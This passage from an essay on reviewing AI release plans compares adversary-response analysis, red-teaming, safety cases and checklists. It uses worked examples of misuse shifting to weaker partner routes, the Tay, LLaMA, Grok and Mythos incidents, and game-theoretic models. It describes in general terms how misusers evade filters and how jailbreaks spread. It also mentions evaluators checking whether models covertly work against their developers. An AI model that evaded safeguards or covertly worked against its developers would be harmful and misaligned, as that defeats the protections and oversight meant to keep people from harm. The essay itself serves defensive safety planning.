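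It helps to have someone other than the safety case's writers play the criminal, because the writers are trying to support the case's main claim, while the player is trying to get money out of the system. Green's role-playing experiments suggest that people predict decisions better by acting out a role than by thinking about it, although he didn't study safety cases.

### AISI's five steps and what developers did in 2026

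AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which Clymer and colleagues used as their starting point, recommends that developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the actors and assumptions they have in mind.
2. List the safeguards, which may keep actors out, stop those who get in from obtaining harmful help, or keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
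4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

A developer following these steps could complete most of an adversary-response analysis, since it would have to name the actors and describe the access rules. But AISI calls for reassessment because safeguards can weaken, for example when new jailbreaks appear. With displacement, the misuse moves elsewhere while the safeguard may be as strong as it was on the first day, so testing it again would only confirm that it still works. A developer can fix this by also reassessing whenever it adds a partner or a comparable model appears elsewhere. The principles leave out security against model theft, so the case of the state unit that steals the weights needs a separate review.

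Developers' own rules also concentrate on safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* says that when a model would substantially contribute to one of its threat scenarios, the company would deploy it once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". Whether this requirement covers displacement depends on what Meta counts as validation. A filter that works well on Meta's own service could pass validation even if people can reach the model by a less guarded route.

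OpenAI has adopted the language of safety cases, but so far mostly for training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not deployment. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to public use. It says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Evaluating access could include questions about partners, but OpenAI's account is mainly about controlling the model itself.

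The first assignments for OpenAI's four outside evaluators also don't include finding out how a fraud ring or a state would respond to a release plan. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These priorities are understandable after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI may study adversaries' responses itself, but these arrangements won't give outsiders a way to check that work.

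### One failure reviewed in three ways

Plan A, from the earlier example, shows how each method would handle the same mistake. After the release, misuse moves from new accounts, where 5% of attempts succeed, to the partner's access, where 40% succeed.

A red team with ordinary accounts would accurately report the 5%. If its instructions included the partner's service, it would quickly find the weakness there, because two in five attempts succeed. But it would have little reason to assess whether attackers would switch to that service, and the developer might treat the weakness as minor because the service accounted for only 10% of past misuse.

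In the safety case example, the developer has improved the safeguards on new accounts until misusers must spend 1.4 months on evasion per month of work. The assistant adds exactly $5 million of expected damage, which just meets the limit. Evading the partner's filters takes only 0.1 months per month of work. If 40% of misusers move to the partner, expected damage is 30 × (0.6 ÷ 2.4 + 0.4 ÷ 1.1) = $18.4 million. Subtracting the $7.5 million that would happen anyway leaves $10.9 million, more than twice the limit.

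A careful reviewer could catch this in two places. Clymer and colleagues require the safeguards in the evaluation to be no stronger than those in deployment, but the partner's filters are weaker than the ones evaluated. They also require a correction within a month, but the developer may need 37 days to see the partner's logs and change its terms. Both problems are obvious to a reviewer who knows about the partner. If the safety case described only the developer's own service, the reviewer might approve a well-made argument about the wrong system.

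In an adversary-response analysis, the partner appears as soon as somebody fills in the recipients column for the criminal group. Playing the turn then reveals the 37 days. But the players can't know that the partner's success rate is 40%. If they guessed 10%, Plan A would seem the right choice even if every actor switched, because Plan B lets 20% through. They need a red team to find out whether the partner's rate is above or below 20%. Fifty independent attempts would usually be enough. If the true rate is 40%, more than ten of them will succeed over 99% of the time.

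Red-teaming alone is enough to stop a release when a single successful attack would be intolerable. It can also be enough to approve a small change, such as replacing one filter with another when everyone reaches the model in the same way. A safety case can be enough for harm that develops slowly if it covers every route to the model and someone independent has tried to disprove its assumptions about the actors.

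Adversary-response analysis is enough by itself when the developer has recent measurements for every route and wants to change only who gets access or when. An example is moving a public release forward by two months without changing the model or its filters.

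## Whether it catches failures that checklists miss

The main argument for adversary-response analysis over checklist review is that a plan can pass a checklist and still fail through displacement or joint failure, both of which depend on what actors do. In a joint failure, one move by an actor defeats several safeguards at once.

Suppose a developer has two filters, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Together they let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same requests. A reviewer with a checklist ticks off both filters in either case, but an actor like GTG-1002, which hid each harmful task inside harmless-looking ones, will look for the requests that both miss.

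The claim also has to account for staff time, because reviewers with unlimited time would find more failures by almost any method. A fair version is that, given the same plan and staff time, reviewers who work through responses find more real failures of these two kinds than reviewers with a good checklist, without raising so many false alarms that nobody can act on the results. No controlled comparison of the two methods on AI releases seems to exist. The available evidence comes from releases that went wrong and from experiments on software.

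### Four releases that went wrong

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016. Microsoft said it had built filters and tested Tay with groups of users. Some users then set out to make Tay offensive, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Within 24 hours, Tay was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler, according to Vice's technology site Motherboard, and Microsoft took it offline.

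An analyst could easily have listed that response. But Microsoft had a reason to expect better, because XiaoIce, its similar chatbot in China, had never met such abuse. The plan therefore assumed that Twitter's users would treat a chatbot the way XiaoIce's users had. Anyone who saw that assumption written down would probably have doubted it.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. It is hard to attribute any particular serious harm to the leak, but Meta had lost control over who used the models. The vetting and the licence failed together, because one recipient defeated both by sharing the files.

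The third case is much larger. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot, including by undressing them. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to a report on Newswav, a news aggregator. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes the guardrails as weak.

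The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled Grok images as sexualised and estimated from this that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH did not examine the original photos or establish consent, so its total doesn't show how many images were non-consensual, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could change it by about 20% either way.

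Removing the images was harder than making them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some images X had removed from posts still opened through a direct link.

Sexualised deepfakes were a familiar problem by then, so a single checklist question would have caught the missing safeguard. Adversary-response analysis might have been more useful for assessing the correction. A reviewer with a checklist could count the paywall of 9 January as a safeguard, whereas a reviewer playing the misuser would say that he already pays or would be willing to. X added further restrictions five days later, which suggests that the paywall wasn't enough but doesn't prove it without counts of the deepfakes made in those five days.

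Adversary-response analysis might also have led X to plan a faster correction. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January, four days before the paywall. At CCDH's average of about 190 sexualised images a minute, four days amounts to roughly 1.1 million images.

The fourth case involves Claude Mythos Preview, and much of it is unconfirmed. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained access to the model without permission. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment (quoted in Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

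According to Bloomberg, as summarised by Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It then used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. The Next Web dates the first access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. If both accounts are right, the group had access for about two weeks before Bloomberg reported it.

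An analyst who tested whether the partner organisations would keep outsiders out would have come close to finding this failure. But the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so the analyst could have examined all of the roughly 50 partners and still missed it. A routine security checklist that covered suppliers might have done better.

| Case | Response an analyst could have listed | Checklist question that could have caught it |
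|---|---|---|
| Tay | Users compete to make it publish abuse | Can users make the system publish words they choose? |
| LLaMA | An approved recipient shares the files | Would one leaked copy defeat all the access rules? |
| Grok | Users undress people in photos | Does the image editor refuse to sexualise real people? |
| Mythos Preview | A contractor lets friends in | Can a supplier's staff reach the model without needing it? |

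All four rows can be filled in for both methods, so these cases give little reason to prefer one over the other. The LLaMA question is the least likely to have appeared on an ordinary checklist, and it is an adversary's response rewritten as a question.

### Hindsight bias

The table is also too easy to fill in because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

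Comments on these releases may well show the same bias. A few days after Tay's launch, The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) called the outcome entirely predictable. Fortune reports that the speed of the Mythos leak didn't surprise David Lindner, a security executive. Both judgements may be right, but neither is evidence that someone would have predicted the failure beforehand.

Studying only failures makes the method look more reliable than it is. Suppose reviewers list 20 responses for each of 100 releases, and five releases go badly wrong, each through a response on the list. Anyone who studies only those five will conclude that the method never misses. But 1,995 of the 2,000 listed responses did not lead to a serious failure, and a developer who had tried to act on all of them would have released very little.

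A better test would give reviewers only the documents that existed before each release, and include releases that went well. It would also have to disguise the cases, as Green did with most of his conflicts, though Tay and LLaMA are probably too famous to disguise.

### Experiments on software inspection

The closest controlled evidence comes from software engineering. In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment in which 48 graduate students inspected requirements specifications, the documents that describe what a program must do. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

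Participants worked in teams of three. Each person searched a specification for faults for up to two hours, and the team then met to combine its findings. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitor with 42 known faults and one for a car's cruise control with 26. All the faults had occurred naturally.

Each team used one of three methods. Some reviewers had only a general description of the kinds of fault to look for. Others had a checklist of questions, such as whether the specification defined all interfaces clearly. In the scenario teams, each reviewer followed a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions, while teammates looked for other classes.

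The next table averages the detection rates that Porter and Votta list for each team.

| Method | Students: share of faults found | Professionals: share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| General description only | 37% | 26% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

Checklists did no better than a general description, and scenarios did better than both. On the water-level document, professionals using scenarios found about 18 of the 42 faults, while those using checklists found about seven, even though the scenario procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

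The professional result is based on six teams and only four inspections per method. When Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio independently repeated the experiment in 1997, they found no advantage for scenarios.

The result is also hard to apply to release plans. Porter and Votta made their scenarios by turning checklist items into procedures, and none of the scenarios contains an adversary. Their experiment therefore compared specific instructions and divided responsibilities with general questions that everyone shared. This supports giving each reviewer one actor to follow, but it provides little evidence about whether imagining that actor's responses helps. Faults in a specification also stay where they are while reviewers look for them, whereas displacement begins only when someone reacts to the plan.

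The finding about meetings may transfer better. Among the professionals, meetings uncovered 5.0% of the total faults but lost 6.7% that individuals had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked reviewers out of some findings and that reviewers forgot others. Fusaro and colleagues also found no benefit from meetings. Release reviewers should therefore write down their findings before they discuss them, and someone should keep the original lists.

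### What users of STRIDE missed

STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security threats, is closer in subject to adversary-response analysis because its users have to think about attackers. They diagram how data moves through a system. For each part, they consider up to six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

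In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use STRIDE on a digital publishing system over three successive years of a course. The first ten teams analysed a version without security controls. On average, 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only 36% of the threats that applied. Four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls, and these averages fell to 76% and 31%.

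The first ten student teams took an average of 33 minutes to find each correct threat, not counting write-up time. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students also didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, which is worrying for any review that ends when the reviewers feel finished.

This study can't show whether STRIDE is better or worse than a checklist, because it had no comparison group. STRIDE also includes checklists, in the form of trees of standard threats. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in one of these trees, so a real threat that a student found outside the trees would have counted as a false positive. That scoring may be sensible for a course on STRIDE, but it would penalise the kind of finding that people recommend adversary-response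 analysis for.

Comparisons between versions of such methods have mostly been inconclusive. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared two variants with 45 students and found no significant difference in correct threats per hour or in the share of reported threats that were correct, but they couldn't show that the variants were equivalent either. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a visual method beat a textual one at finding threats, and a later replication in which the two were equivalent. One good result for adversary-response analysis would therefore be limited evidence that it catches failures that checklists miss.

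In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two techniques in industry. Participants who assessed risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out detailed attack scenarios. Those who left risk until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. This was a case study, so differences between the participants may explain some of the result. But the result is still a good reason not to judge a method by its total number of findings.

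### What checklists do well

Checklists take little time. One person can finish a 40-item checklist in two hours if each item takes three minutes. Playing the 13 shortlisted responses once takes at least 13 person-hours, because it requires two players and a judge, not counting the time spent writing the profiles and the matrix.

Checklists are also easy to repeat. Two reviewers who check whether the developer can suspend a partner's access should usually agree, and a third can repeat the check next year. Two groups that role-play the same criminal may get different results because one had a more inventive player. This consistency matters to a regulator or auditor who has to treat companies alike.

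Checklists work best for catching known omissions, and the Grok case shows how much harm a known omission can do. An imaginative team might spend an afternoon on how a state unit would steal the model's weights and never check whether the image editor refuses to undress people. A checklist prompts reviewers to check this even after they have lost interest in it.

A checklist can also improve, because its items capture lessons from earlier inspections, as Porter and Votta note. After a failure involving a weakly guarded partner, a developer can add the question "Is any route to the model less guarded than the others?" Asking it would reveal the weakness in Plan A in minutes. The advantage of adversary-response analysis may therefore be largest the first time a kind of failure appears. Afterwards, a checklist can catch the same kind of failure with less effort, at least until actors change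 their behaviour again.

### A fair trial

Researchers could test the claim directly by giving the same release plans to teams that use different methods. They would need to plant faults in the plans, because otherwise nobody would know how many faults the teams missed. The faults should include known omissions, joint failures and displacement, and a few plans should have no planted faults.

The checklist has to be a good one, written by people who want it to do well in the comparison. A third group should review the plans without any set method, since the checklist teams in Porter and Votta's experiment did no better than reviewers with only a general description. Every team should get the same staff time, such as three people for eight hours, including time spent writing profiles. Each team should use only one method, because people can't easily forget a method they have just learned. Porter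 and Votta didn't let teams go back from scenarios to a checklist for this reason.

The people who plant the faults should favour neither method and should record every fault before the reviews begin. Judges should see each finding in a standard format, without knowing which method produced it. The judges also need a separate category for real faults that nobody planted, to avoid the scoring problem in the STRIDE study.

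The results for one plan with ten planted faults might look like this. The figures are invented.

| | Checklist | Adversary-response analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Known omissions found, out of 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint failures found, out of 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Displacement found, out of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| False findings | 2 | 9 |

The breakdown supports using both methods, because the checklist teams found the two omissions that the others missed. The totals alone, five and six, would suggest that the methods performed almost equally. If each false finding takes four hours to investigate, adversary-response analysis also requires an extra 28 hours of work after the review ends. The judges should rate severity too, because the extra time is worthwhile only if the additional faults are serious enough.

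The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points in the share of faults found, researchers would need about 44 teams per method if teams vary as much as the first ten STRIDE teams did, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With three methods and three people per team, that is 396 people. If the standard deviation is 12 points, about the widest spread among student inspection teams that used the same method on the same document, 11 teams per method would be enough. Having each team review several plans would also help, because luck on any one plan would matter less.

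Planted faults include only failures that somebody has already imagined, so researchers could add a slower test on real releases. Before each release, a checklist team and a response-analysis team would each list the five failures they consider most likely and give the sealed list to an outsider. After a year, judges would compare both lists with the misuse that the developer and others had recorded. The judges would miss any misuse that nobody detected, but the sealed lists would keep either team from claiming afterwards that it had predicted a failure it didn't list.

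## Why many actors with different aims limit the method

A military staff usually knows which enemy it is planning against. That enemy has a commander, a mission and a limited number of troops, and analysts can study how it has fought before. A developer releasing an AI system faces a changing mix of fraudsters, state hacking units, harassers, ideologues and people who are only curious. They have no common mission, so no single best response can represent them all.

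Actors with different aims could react very differently to an identity check, for example. A fraudster will compare the price of a false identity with what he expects to earn, while a state unit probably has false identities already. A harasser may give his real name because he doesn't expect anyone to investigate. Someone who gets around safeguards for fun may even prefer a harder check.

Separate actors can also do things at the same time that a single opponent would have to choose between. A commander who sends a brigade north no longer has it in the south, so his enemy's staff can reasonably test one course of action at a time. Misusers don't share a budget, so one group's activity doesn't use up another's resources. If four unrelated groups stand out in the same weekly log and one analyst needs two days to investigate each, the developer won't understand the last one until day 8. Reviewers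 who play each group's turn separately will record a two-day delay for each. They can partly correct this by replaying the important turns with several actors active at once.

### How many actors have to switch

The original two-plan example had everyone either keep to past habits or move to the easier route. Suppose instead that a share *p* of attempts comes from actors who switch routes, and the rest still divide 90 to 10 between new accounts and the partner. The success rate under Plan A is then:

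(1 − *p*) × 8.5% + *p* × 40% = 8.5% + 31.5% × *p*

Under Plan B it is 20% for any *p*, so Plan A is better only when *p* is below 11.5 ÷ 31.5, or about 36.5%. This agrees with the earlier break-even point of 43% of attempts going through the partner, because a tenth of the attempts by people who don't switch also go through the partner.

But this treats every success as equally bad. Suppose a success by an actor who switches does *k* times as much harm as a success by anyone else. Compared with Plan B, Plan A lowers the success rate by 11.5 percentage points for actors who stay and raises it by 20 percentage points for those who switch. Plan A does less harm only if (1 − *p*) × 11.5 is greater than *p* × 20 × *k*.

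| Attempts by actors who switch | Success rate under Plan A | Plan B does less harm if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 57 |
| 5% | 10.1% | 11 |
| 20% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| 36.5% | 20% | 1 |

In the second row, Plan A lets through about half as many attempts as Plan B. If the casual fraudsters who stay take $1,000 per success and the organised groups who switch take $50,000, *k* is 50 and Plan B is still clearly better. The actors with the most to gain have the most reason to look for the easier route, so a reviewer who counts only successful attempts will probably choose Plan A too often.

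Safeguards have the same problem when they deter only opportunists, as Commey assumes for open weights. If they prevent half of the opportunistic misuse, they cut total harm by 40% when opportunists cause 80% of it, but by only 10% when opportunists cause 20%. Reviewers can rate each safeguard separately for each class of actor, but they also have to estimate how much harm each class causes, which is usually harder.

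### Small harms in large numbers

A worst-case scenario is a poor way to find harm that comes in small amounts. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints reporting losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 each. No reviewer would list a loss of that size as an actor's most dangerous response. California's SB 53, like the Illinois bill, defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. It would take about 52,000 average complaints to reach that amount, but the year's reported losses were more than 16 times as large.

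*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in bulk to states. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. About $50 billion of this, or 73%, would come from the bottom two tiers, through phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware.

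The 73% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline for each kind of attack so that the total would match an outside estimate of global cybercrime, and they say the dominance of the bottom tiers is a modelling choice. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which they expect to be greatest against these common attacks. If AI-assisted defence prevented 63% of the added harm from the bottom two tiers, those tiers would account for only half of the remaining total.

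Still, a release review should include a yearly total of harm for each class of actor as well as a worst case, because a plan can pass every worst-case test yet slightly harm a million people.

### When one actor's discovery spreads

Reviewers often calculate as if actors succeed or fail independently. Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a filter each month, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. About ten will succeed in a typical month, and more than 20 will succeed in a month only about once every 50 years.

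Now suppose that nobody can get past the filter alone, but each month there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a method that all 1,000 people then use. The average is still ten successes a month, but the developer will typically see none for years and then 1,000 in one month. A team that can handle 20 cases a month would almost always keep up if people succeeded independently, but 1,000 cases in one month would overwhelm it.

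Commey's model assumes that each actor finds a substitute independently and that no event affects everyone at once, a limitation he acknowledges. A leak like LLaMA's is such an event. It would remove the lead that well-resourced adversaries have over slower defenders, but it would also give a substitute to opportunists, who had almost none before.

Actors also sell to each other. One scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) involves initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access. Anterola and colleagues note that stolen passwords can be the first step in a ransomware attack, although their totals treat password theft and ransomware as separate. A developer that stops a broker may therefore prevent attacks by several of his customers, and reviewers who study only the broker will underestimate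 the benefit of stopping him.

Copying also helps the developer. If 1,000 people use the same method on a hosted model, one fix may stop all of them. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. This could give the developer time to prepare a fix, although the seller can still sell the same method to someone else.

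Reviewers can list "telling other people" as a separate response in the response matrix. In a simulation, they can treat publication as one event that raises many actors' chances together.

### People who do not calculate and aims nobody listed

The developer's records are a better guide to casual misusers than best-response calculations, but they can mislead if a seller appears later, because a few strategic actors can be enough to make a whole population behave strategically. Suppose people who understand that the partner route is easier make 5% of attempts. If one of them starts selling access and his customers make another 35%, the share *p* rises from 5% to 40%. That is past the break-even point, although most of them have never thought about the choice.

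Unlisted aims are harder to deal with. Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its actor, target and method, and treat the actor's intent as following from these three. They also measure all harm in dollars. Both simplifications are reasonable for modelling cybercrime, but they would leave out most of the harm in the Grok case, where users sexualised photos of real people.

Reviewers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate roughly how often they will meet an unfamiliar aim. They count the aims that appear in only one recorded case and divide by the total number of cases. If six aims appear once each among 200 cases, about 3% of the next cases will probably involve an aim not yet recorded. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful those cases will be, and it is reliable only if future cases resemble past ones. They may not, because a new system could attract people who had no use for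 the old one.

### Misuse that nobody detects

All of these estimates depend on which actors the developer catches. Suppose it detects half of the attempts by actors who stay on their usual route and a tenth of those by actors who switch. It records 88 attempts by actors who stayed and 12 by actors who switched, so *p* appears to be 12%. The true numbers are about 176 and 120, which makes *p* about 41%. The developer would therefore choose Plan A when Plan B would be better, even though its records of the attempts it detected are accurate.

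The developer can measure its detection rates by having staff imitate misuse on each route without telling the analysts. If the analysts catch 50 of 100 imitated attempts through new accounts and 10 of 100 through the partner, the developer can correct the records as above, dividing the number of cases recorded on each route by that route's detection rate. But this works only for behaviour that the staff know how to imitate. The analysts might catch almost none of the requests from a state unit that hides them among real security work, and if they record no cases, the corrected count is still zero.

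Data from outside the company have a similar gap. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's $16.6 billion as a lower bound and use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under-reporting explains some of the difference, but the larger figure also covers the whole world and includes spending on defence, so the difference doesn't measure how much crime goes unreported.

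### Bayesian Stackelberg games

Game theorists have a standard way to represent several kinds of opponent. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a plan without knowing which type of follower will respond. Each type has its own payoffs and therefore its own best response. If *P*(*θ*) is the probability of type *θ*, the leader chooses:

the *d* that maximises the sum, over all types *θ*, of *P*(*θ*) × *U*(*d*, BR<sub>*θ*</sub>(*d*))

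A developer can use each type's share of attempts as its probability. If one type stays, the other switches, and every success counts as equally harmful, this formula gives the same 36.5% break-even point.

Choosing between two plans against five types is easy because there are only ten best responses to find. The choice gets much harder when the leader can also randomise, for example by auditing the partner on unpredictable days, because there are infinitely many ways to mix the options.

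In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how hard it is to compute the leader's best mixture. A computer can do this efficiently when there is one follower whose payoffs the leader knows. For each of the follower's possible responses, it uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to find the leader's best mixture among those that would make the follower choose that response. It then keeps the best of these mixtures.

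With several types, each may respond differently to the same mixture, so this approach has to check every combination of responses. If every type has three possible responses, five types produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations and 20 types produce about 3.5 billion. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every case efficiently as the number of types grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

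This matters less for a release review, because a review with five types and a handful of plans is small enough to solve by trying every combination. Later researchers also found faster algorithms, and security agencies have used leader-follower games to plan airport protection, assign air marshals to flights and schedule port patrols.

In the game, the leader faces one follower of unknown type, while a developer faces all the types in the same month. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but the workload for the developer's staff differs. The types also respond only to the leader, so the game leaves out a curious user who copies a criminal's method, unless somebody adds the copying by hand.

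### Using a few classes, with a limit for each

The easiest remedy is to divide actors into a few classes, and Murray and colleagues give some reason to think this is necessary. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing to espionage by leading states. In seven of them, the AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated harm. But they found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Reviewers therefore can't study one class and assume that AI helps the others predictably more or less.

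The evidence is tentative. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, and language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Reviewers can also set a limit on harm for each class, as in the earlier choice between three plans, but the total allowed then depends on how someone divides the population. Three classes with a limit of 8 each allow a total of 24. If the developer splits one of them, criminal groups, into five classes with the same limit each, the resulting seven classes allow a total of 56, although nobody has become safer. Reviewers can prevent this by also setting an overall limit and fixing the classes before they see any results.

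### Modelling a population

A population model estimates how many actors there are and what they do in a year. Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage per year is 200 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $20 million. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 50 to 800, the expected damage ranges from $5 million to $80 million. In the study, experts disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of actors, than about how it would change probabilities. Better tests of safeguards would do little to reduce that disagreement.

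These models account adequately for the number of actors but mostly leave out the actors' choices. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, so their model can't be used to compare two sets of access rules. Anterola and colleagues represent access rules as a number that multiplies the harm expected under public access. By their central estimates, restricted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

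They warn that these multipliers are their own assumptions. Accepting only 1.5% of applicants also doesn't necessarily cut harm by 98.5%, because those accepted may include the best impostors. To estimate the reduction, reviewers have to return to the response matrix and work out how each class would respond to the vetting.

### Drawing responses at random

Random sampling can make the matrix more representative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on repeated random draws, to combine experts' estimates into a distribution for the total risk. Reviewers could similarly choose which responses to play out by drawing an actor in proportion to the actor's class's share of attempts, then one of the actor's responses in proportion to how often they expect the actor to use it.

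This would include common second choices, such as the reseller that the earlier shortlist left out. It would also give a rough estimate of the developer's overall failure rate. If the developer fails to counter 15 of 50 randomly chosen responses, the rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, 50 turns take nearly 17 hours.

Sampling can easily miss rare disasters. Fifty draws have a 61% chance of missing a response that accounts for 1% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰), and that response could be the theft of the weights. Reviewers should therefore play the most dangerous response for each class even if it isn't drawn, and leave these added runs out of the estimated average. Before drawing the actors, they should also decide at random whether a method has become public. Otherwise the sample will treat people who copy each other as independent. Even with these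 changes, sampling can't produce a response missing from the list.

### Repeating the analysis after release

A population changes after release, so the developer needs to keep estimating the shares. It could reconsider Plan A when *p* reaches 30%, before the break-even point. It would need about 190 detected cases to distinguish 30% from 36.5% with reasonable confidence, and more if it has to correct for poor detection. A large service might collect that many in a week. For rare attacks by states, the developer may never have enough cases, so waiting for them would be reckless.

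Repeating the analysis also becomes less useful as more developers release comparable systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, the AI company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build such a system, one developer's account bans and access rules affect a smaller share of the misuse.

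Bernardi and colleagues recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once people have it. Against targeted phishing emails, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the emails, and limit how many people can open sensitive files. These measures help against a fraudster, a spy or someone whose aim nobody thought of. A release plan could include funding for some of them. But they don't protect everyone, since phishing training doesn't help someone depicted in a sexualised deepfake. Organisations the developer doesn't control would also have to do much of the work.

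### The limits that remain

Classes and sampling make the method usable for a mixed population, but the number of unrecorded actors stays uncertain. Reviewers can only try a range of values and prefer a plan that still works near the worst of them. If *p* could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 60%, a more precise calculation with *p* set at 30% would give them false confidence.

Aims that the review didn't anticipate also remain a problem, particularly for open weights, because the developer can't recall the weights after seeing what people try. With a hosted model, the developer can start with a small release and add any new kind of actor to the list before widening access.

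Better data can't settle how to compare different kinds of harm, either. The break-even table needs a value for *k*, which is easy to define when every actor is stealing money but much harder when those who stay are small-time fraudsters and those who switch are harassers making sexual images of people they know. When 5% of attempts come from actors who switch, the choice between Plan A and Plan B depends on whether one such image is worse than about 11 thefts of $1,000. A dollar figure for the image would only hide that judgement, so reviewers should write down the ratio they used and ask victims of each harm whether it seems right.
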